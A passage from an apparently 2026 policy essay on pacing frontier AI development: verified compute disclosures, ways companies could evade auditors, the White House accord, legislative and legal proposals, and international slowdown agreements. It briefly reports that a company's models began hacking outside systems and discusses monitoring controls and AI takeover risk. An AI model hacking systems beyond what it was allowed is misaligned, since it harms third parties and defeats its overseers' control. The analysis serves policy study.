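The first two rows count as capabilities work and add up to 66%. If a company promised to cut this to 20%, its rivals could check the next disclosure to see whether it had.

According to Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, the auditor has to check that the chips it can see are doing what the company claims and that the company has no others. Lifland argues that nearly every kind of slowdown depends on this, even those whose terms don't mention computing power. To enforce a waiting period, for instance, auditors would have to know that no internal job was running the new model and that the copies serving customers weren't secretly doing research for the company. A company could also switch off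 its safety monitoring on chips that nobody knew about.

Lifland adds that if auditors could verify only training runs, companies could keep improving their algorithms while training was paused. As with the hardware overhang, the unused improvements might cause a jump in capabilities when training resumed, or Chinese developers might steal them.

Larsen and Dean don't think the basic method is good enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have too much to gain by cheating. A company could use chips elsewhere or label capabilities work as safety research. The mislabeling could happen without anyone lying. If safety projects get chips more easily, researchers will describe their work as safety, and many of them will believe it. Some business customers also don't let an AI company keep their conversations, so the log would show how much text the model processed but not what it was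 about, leaving auditors with less evidence.

They think extra measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to deceive them. An error of that size would make strict caps harder to trust than loose ones. Suppose it lets a company hide 6% of its total computing power, and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Under a 20% cap, the company could use 26% for capabilities and work about 14% faster than an honest rival. Under the 5% cap that Lifland and colleagues proposed, it could use 11% and work about 48% faster.

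Misreporting the figures also needs to have legal consequences. Larsen and Dean would first put the figures in the safety framework that California already requires, and later move them to financial reports or a regulation with stronger penalties. Anthropic's stock market listing makes this more practical, since executives who mislead shareholders can face lawsuits and prosecution.

### What would make companies keep their word?

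#### The White House accord

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that frontier companies are meant to set up:

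- controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill the same day, so no new law backed the accord.

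The accord doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It could delay a model if an auditor found a fault and the board insisted on repairs, but a company with a weak board could sign it and change very little. The news that day gave a reason to doubt that companies will police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

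The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. That may make some joint work politically easier, but it doesn't exempt them from antitrust law. Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks seemed to regard the job as done. The text mentions that the measures might eventually be worth turning into law.

#### Amodei's five principles

In November, Amodei outlined such a law, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes the details. The table adds each part's probable effect on the pace of development.

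| Principle | What the law would require | Would it slow companies down? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a frontier model enters training or internal use, and disclosure of serious incidents | Slightly |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or internal training | Only if they block something |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Not by themselves |
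| Speed limit | A waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one | Yes, and more as AI speeds up research |
| Pacing | A block on models whose safety and security haven't kept up with their capabilities | Anything from no delay to a long halt |

This would penalize companies for racing, which they can't do to each other. It is still only an outline, but Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that companies need regulation as well as liability for the harm they cause.

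#### A ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, described in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would slow American companies more than any other widely noticed proposal before Congress, but it has not become law, and Trump would almost certainly veto it.

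In November, Casar made a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That might attract more votes, but its effect would depend on how the law defined recursive self-improvement. AI already does most of the programming at the largest developers, so a ban on all AI help with AI research would immediately change how every frontier company works. A ban only on research without any people in charge might not affect anyone yet.

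#### A lawsuit

On November 12, several non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on the companies' own warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

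A court order would bind all five companies at once, which no voluntary promise can do. But a judge would have to conclude that building these models is an unfair business practice, and would probably hesitate to stop an entire industry when legislators haven't. The suit doesn't slow anyone down until a court rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI now face one lawsuit for allegedly agreeing to slow down and another for not stopping, and in both cases the plaintiffs quote executives who spoke openly about the danger. Company lawyers may conclude that it is safer for executives not to discuss the danger at all.

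### What could countries agree on?

None of these American measures would bind developers in China. Amodei ranks international agreements by difficulty in his September essay, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require countries to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Amodei compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side with enough to deter the other. He thinks slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

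AI training is harder to monitor than missiles. Satellite photos can show a missile silo, but not whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Two detailed proposals deal with this problem in different ways.

The AI Futures Project's "Plan A", from July 2026, would delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios describes the plan as a verified slowdown between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would keep scaling up slowly. The companies would be open about everything except their model weights, so outsiders could check their work.

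The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, only about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. People could keep using existing models.

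| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Slow growth in capabilities until 2040 | No large training runs, and no research that would make superintelligence easier to build |
| Checks | Openness about nearly everything companies do | Registration and monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s |
| Main difficulty | Telling slow progress from fast progress | Finding small groups of chips and secret research |

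MIRI's limit is easier to enforce, because inspectors who find a large training run know immediately that someone has broken the rules. Under Plan A, they would also have to measure how fast companies are improving their models, and a 6% error could hide a lot of research. But MIRI's checks would reach far more organizations, including many universities and medium-sized companies, because 16 H100s cost roughly half a million dollars in 2025. The limit might also have to fall as better algorithms did more with the same amount of computation.

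The two proposals lead to different responses to cheating. MIRI's agreement would allow members to use economic sanctions and, if those failed, sabotage or military force, because it treats a secret superintelligence project as a threat to everyone's life. That might deter cheating, but it could also start the war that critics of an AI race fear, perhaps over a false alarm. Under a slow but continuing programme like Plan A's, a country that caught its rival cheating could speed up again, since it would still have its data centres, researchers and latest models. That threat is more believable, but carrying it out would restart the race with more capable models than before.

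Plan A is probably easier to sign because each country would give up less, but it would reveal more about how each one builds its models. A Chinese inspector who could see everything except the weights of an American model would learn how to build one, and American inspectors would learn the same in China. If each government believes it is ahead, neither will like the exchange. The halt MIRI proposes would reveal less about current methods, but governments would have to accept it while companies and voters watched a profitable industry stop growing.

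Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Their September deal to share information about incidents is closest to Amodei's easier steps. It would let officials practise exchanging sensitive information before they had to verify a speed limit.

### Who should set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doesn't think the leader of the company that is winning the race should design the rules for it. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He thinks the government should use its existing powers more aggressively, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

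The first part of this argument is stronger against voluntary pacing than against a law. Anthropic could shorten its own 14-day wait at any time, but it would have to obey a waiting period set by Congress, which would slow the leading company most. Karpf is right that a company that helps write the rules will know where they are weak. Legislators can reduce this problem by taking technical advice from people the companies don't employ, though few such people know how frontier models are trained.

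Others are more afraid of the government. An agency that could block a model could also punish a company for its politics or give a friendly one a head start. This is plausible in 2026. Trump's supporters treat Amodei as a villain, according to Basu, and the administration has already ordered Anthropic to suspend a model once, on national security grounds. If officials controlled both the pace of AI and the most capable models, they might also be tempted to keep those models for themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's warning about a small group seizing power with obedient AI applies to governments as much as to companies.

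Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. How much risk to accept for faster medical progress isn't a technical question, and ordinary people with no shares in an AI company and no election to win could reasonably decide it. They would be less suited to deciding whether a particular model may be trained next week, and they would need governments to enforce their decisions.

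Fear of government control is another reason to start with fixed rules rather than case-by-case approval. An official who can lengthen the wait for one model has many more chances to do favours than one who must enforce a 60-day wait for everyone. That power therefore needs published reasons and a right of appeal to the courts.

### Which kind of pacing could win support?

Leicht divides pacing into three kinds: limits on what goes into AI research, such as computing power; safety standards companies must meet before going further; and limits on how much progress companies may make at a time. He thinks a lasting system would use all three, one after another.

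Limits on computing power appeal to people who dislike safety regulation. Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift more of its computing power from research to serving users. Sacks, who is sceptical of recursive self-improvement, also likes putting more computing power into good products. Leicht notes that cynics might see why this suits Meta, which is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs. Such limits are easy to agree to because nobody has to accept a theory about how dangerous AI is, but Leicht warns that they are fairly easy to game.

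Safety standards would be supported mostly by people who already want regulation, including Amodei, and opposed by those who fear an approval office in Washington. Support for a speed limit is harder to predict. Leicht points out that someone could oppose every safety requirement and still want slower progress, because it gives defenders time to react. He thinks pacing could also be good policy for people who want AI to succeed quickly, because the outcome they should fear most is a crackdown close to nationalization, which becomes more likely if AI moves so fast that politicians panic.

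He doubts that China will hold politicians back much longer. He thinks the American lead is large enough, and events are moving fast enough, that both Congress and the executive branch might soon restrict AI without a deal with Beijing. The White House showed no sign of this in September, when it preferred an agreement without penalties. But Leicht expects incidents to continue, and each one makes it harder for a president to tell companies to police themselves.

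A limit on computing power may be the most likely first step. The AI Futures Project wants one to buy time before an AI takeover, and people like Sacks can see it as a way to get better products. The two sides would probably disagree as soon as someone proposed a specific limit.
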